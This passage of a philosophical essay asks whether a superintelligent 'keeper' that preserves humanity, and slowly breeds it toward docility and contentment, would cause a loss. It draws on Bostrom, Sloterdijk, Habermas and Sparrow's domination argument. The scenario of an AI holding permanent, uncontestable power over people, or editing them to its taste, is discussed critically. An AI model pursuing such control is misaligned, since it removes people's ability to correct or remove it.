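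Docility is a harder case than the loss of consciousness. Suppose the keeper's application system for having children slowly breeds out resentment of supervision. Few people enjoy resentment, and its main use is to make them resist those who abuse power. Resistance might achieve nothing against a superintelligence. Selection for calmness can also have narrow effects, as it did in junglefowl, so kept people might become docile without losing their music, jokes and friendships. Someone who values independence for its own sake would still see a loss, but would need a separate argument for that view.

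People also disagree about which traits are valuable, and evolution shaped their opinions. Bostrom says our inclination towards art, play and friendship was adaptive in our past. Our descendants under a keeper might come to like other things because liking them was adaptive in captivity. There is a stronger case for valuing consciousness and the capacity for enjoyment than for valuing any particular taste, because without them nothing could go well or badly for anyone.

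A population could lose a great deal even if it kept everything it valued. Bostrom thinks it would be a disaster if minds like ours survived with an ever smaller share of the world's resources, because they could have done so much with the rest. But a humanity confined to a small reserve would suffer that loss as soon as the keeper set up the reserve, before any genes had changed.

### Consent and control

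Nobody consents to the genes they are born with, so a lack of consent alone cannot make a genetic change wrong. The objection has to be that another agent directed the change. No agent directs ordinary evolution, and doctors do not treat patients in order to change later generations. Parents are harder to exempt from this objection, because they choose their partners and some now choose among embryos.

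A superintelligent keeper that approved every application for a child would not be trying to selectively breed people, but it would presumably notice the effect on later generations. If it could easily stop the change, it would be choosing to let the change continue.

The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk argued that people have always shaped one another. In his 1999 lecture "Rules for the Human Zoo", he described humanism as a way of taming people through reading, and suggested that genetic engineering might take over the task as books lost their influence. The lecture caused an uproar in Germany, where some journalists accused him of sympathy with Nazi eugenics.

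Long thinks Sloterdijk redefined education as genetic "taming" and seemed to support positive eugenics, which aims to make favoured traits more common. Conty argues that Sloterdijk's celebration of the posthuman kept him from seeing a modern form of barbarism. Sloterdijk said he only wanted to open a debate.

He was right that there is no untamed humanity for a keeper to spoil, but a long history of taming people through education does little to justify breeding them for tameness. Pupils can reject what they were taught, and their children are not born with it, whereas selection changes what children inherit before they can object.

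Sloterdijk blamed the philosopher Jürgen Habermas for stirring up the opposition. Habermas later argued that people whose genes someone else had designed might be unable to see themselves as that person's equals. He made an exception for preventing grave diseases, since one can presume the future child would agree.

This concern about equality helps distinguish parents from a keeper. Children grow up and can argue with their parents, leave them and outlive them. Different parents also want different things for their children. A keeper could remain in charge of everyone indefinitely.

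Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, bases his objection entirely on inequality of power. He begins with AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we are lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow argues that even a kind owner's pets are unfree.

He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination. One agent dominates another if it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful agent to respect the interests of the people affected, as they judge them. By this definition, a dog with the run of the house is still dominated, because its freedom lasts only as long as its owner allows.

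Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even under a friendly AI that interfered only for their good, perhaps after asking them. In his view, people are free under a government only if they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Its power to harm people would be enough to make them unfree, even if it never used that power. He admits that such a case tests the limits of our intuitions about liberty, and that people might sometimes be right to accept life as pets.

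Sparrow's argument gives no reason to object to evolution, medicine or the ordinary choices of parents. It also gives little reason to object to genetic change, since the keeper would dominate people from its first day in power. Inherited docility would still make their position worse, because they would lose the wish to contest the keeper's decisions, and even a keeper willing to listen would hear no complaints.

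The argument also conflicts with Bostrom's remedy for harmful evolution, a singleton that would make the traits people value reproductively successful again. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a widely shared moral code. To remain stable, it would have to prevent internal challenges to its constitution, but Sparrow thinks people are free only if such challenges are possible. Bostrom accepts that creating a singleton might increase the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression. People might therefore have to give up the ability to remove a power in order to have it protect what they value.

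### The case that nothing would be lost

Dogs would be bad at hunting elk, but they are better suited than wolves to living in a flat, and few people who love dogs would release them into a forest for their own good. People who had evolved to suit the keeper's world might likewise live better in it than we would. Brüne attributes much modern obesity, diabetes and heart disease to a mismatch between our evolved bodies and our surroundings. Descendants without such a mismatch might be grateful for the change.

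We already differ from our own ancestors. If the self-domestication hypothesis is right, we are tamer and less violent than they were, and hardly anyone wants to reverse that change. No generation has a right to have its successors resemble it. The descendants of a preserved humanity could not complain that the change had made them worse off, because without it different people would have been born instead. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

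Preventing change could also do harm. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that governs people by the values of the 2020s, even as humanity grows wiser over tens of thousands of years and finds those values confining. They list this as one way an AI's concern for people could go wrong, along with editing people to suit the AI's taste.

These arguments defeat the idea that any departure from present-day humanity is a loss. But people adapted to their surroundings could still live badly, because selection favours traits that leave more offspring, even when those traits make life worse. In the captive white-footed mice, mothers that did more backflips had more young. If backflipping also reflects distress, selection was making the mice both fitter and more distressed.

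The non-identity problem also has a limit, because a change can be a loss even if it leaves nobody worse off. Bostrom's world of unconscious machines would contain nobody who was worse off than before, but it would still be a terrible outcome.

### A population bred for contentment

Suppose a keeper confines people to a comfortable island. Those who mind confinement least have the most children, and after 40 generations nearly everyone is happy there and refuses an offer to leave.

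The islanders' happiness could be entirely real. Selecting the Russian foxes for tameness also lowered their stress hormones, so it changed more than their outward behaviour. Someone who thinks that only happiness and suffering matter would have good reason to say the islanders had lost nothing.

Their contentment says very little about whether they have lost anything else, because selection would have made them content in either case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why:

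odds of a loss, given contentment = prior odds × P(content | loss) ÷ P(content | no loss)

If an islander has a 99% chance of being content whether or not the island deprives people of something important, an islander's contentment leaves the odds of such a loss unchanged. The first arrivals' contentment would be better evidence, because nobody had selected them for it. If 30% of them would be content on an island that deprived them of something important and 90% on one that did not, each contented person chosen at random would cut the odds of a loss to a third of their previous value.

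Our own dislike of the island does not settle the question either. People may hate confinement partly because ancestors who avoided it left more children, and that origin would not prove that confinement is always bad.

Sparrow also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. The test depends on people usually having an accurate sense of their relationships. The islanders might look calmly into the keeper's cameras even though the keeper could still do whatever it liked to them, so passing the test would show only that they had stopped being afraid.

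The mouse experiment with frozen embryos suggests a better method. The keeper could store embryos before the selection began and later raise a few children from them in the same homes and schools as everyone else. If they were happy too, the island itself would probably be part of the reason. If they hated living there, selection would be the likelier explanation for the others' contentment. But it would be cruel to run this test by creating people who might well be miserable.

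Bostrom suggests a different safeguard for people who alter their own minds. They could authorise friends, or a copy of their earlier self, to reverse any change they would not have approved of beforehand. This might work well for one person over a short period. Over 40 generations, it would let people overrule their descendants long after they had died. Ancestors who approved of slavery, for example, would have blocked moral improvements such as abolition.

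Plato considered a similar population in the *Statesman*, which Sloterdijk discussed in his lecture. In a myth, a god tends people as herdsmen tend animals, and food grows without work. The main speaker says these people were far happier than those of his own day if they used their leisure to seek wisdom, but not if they only ate, drank and told stories.

The same approach would work better for the islanders than asking whether they were content. An observer could find out whether they knew of other ways to live and were able to weigh an argument for leaving. It would be hard to insist they were mistaken if they understood what they were giving up and chose to stay. But if selection had removed their ability to consider whether to leave, they would have lost something important, however happy they were.
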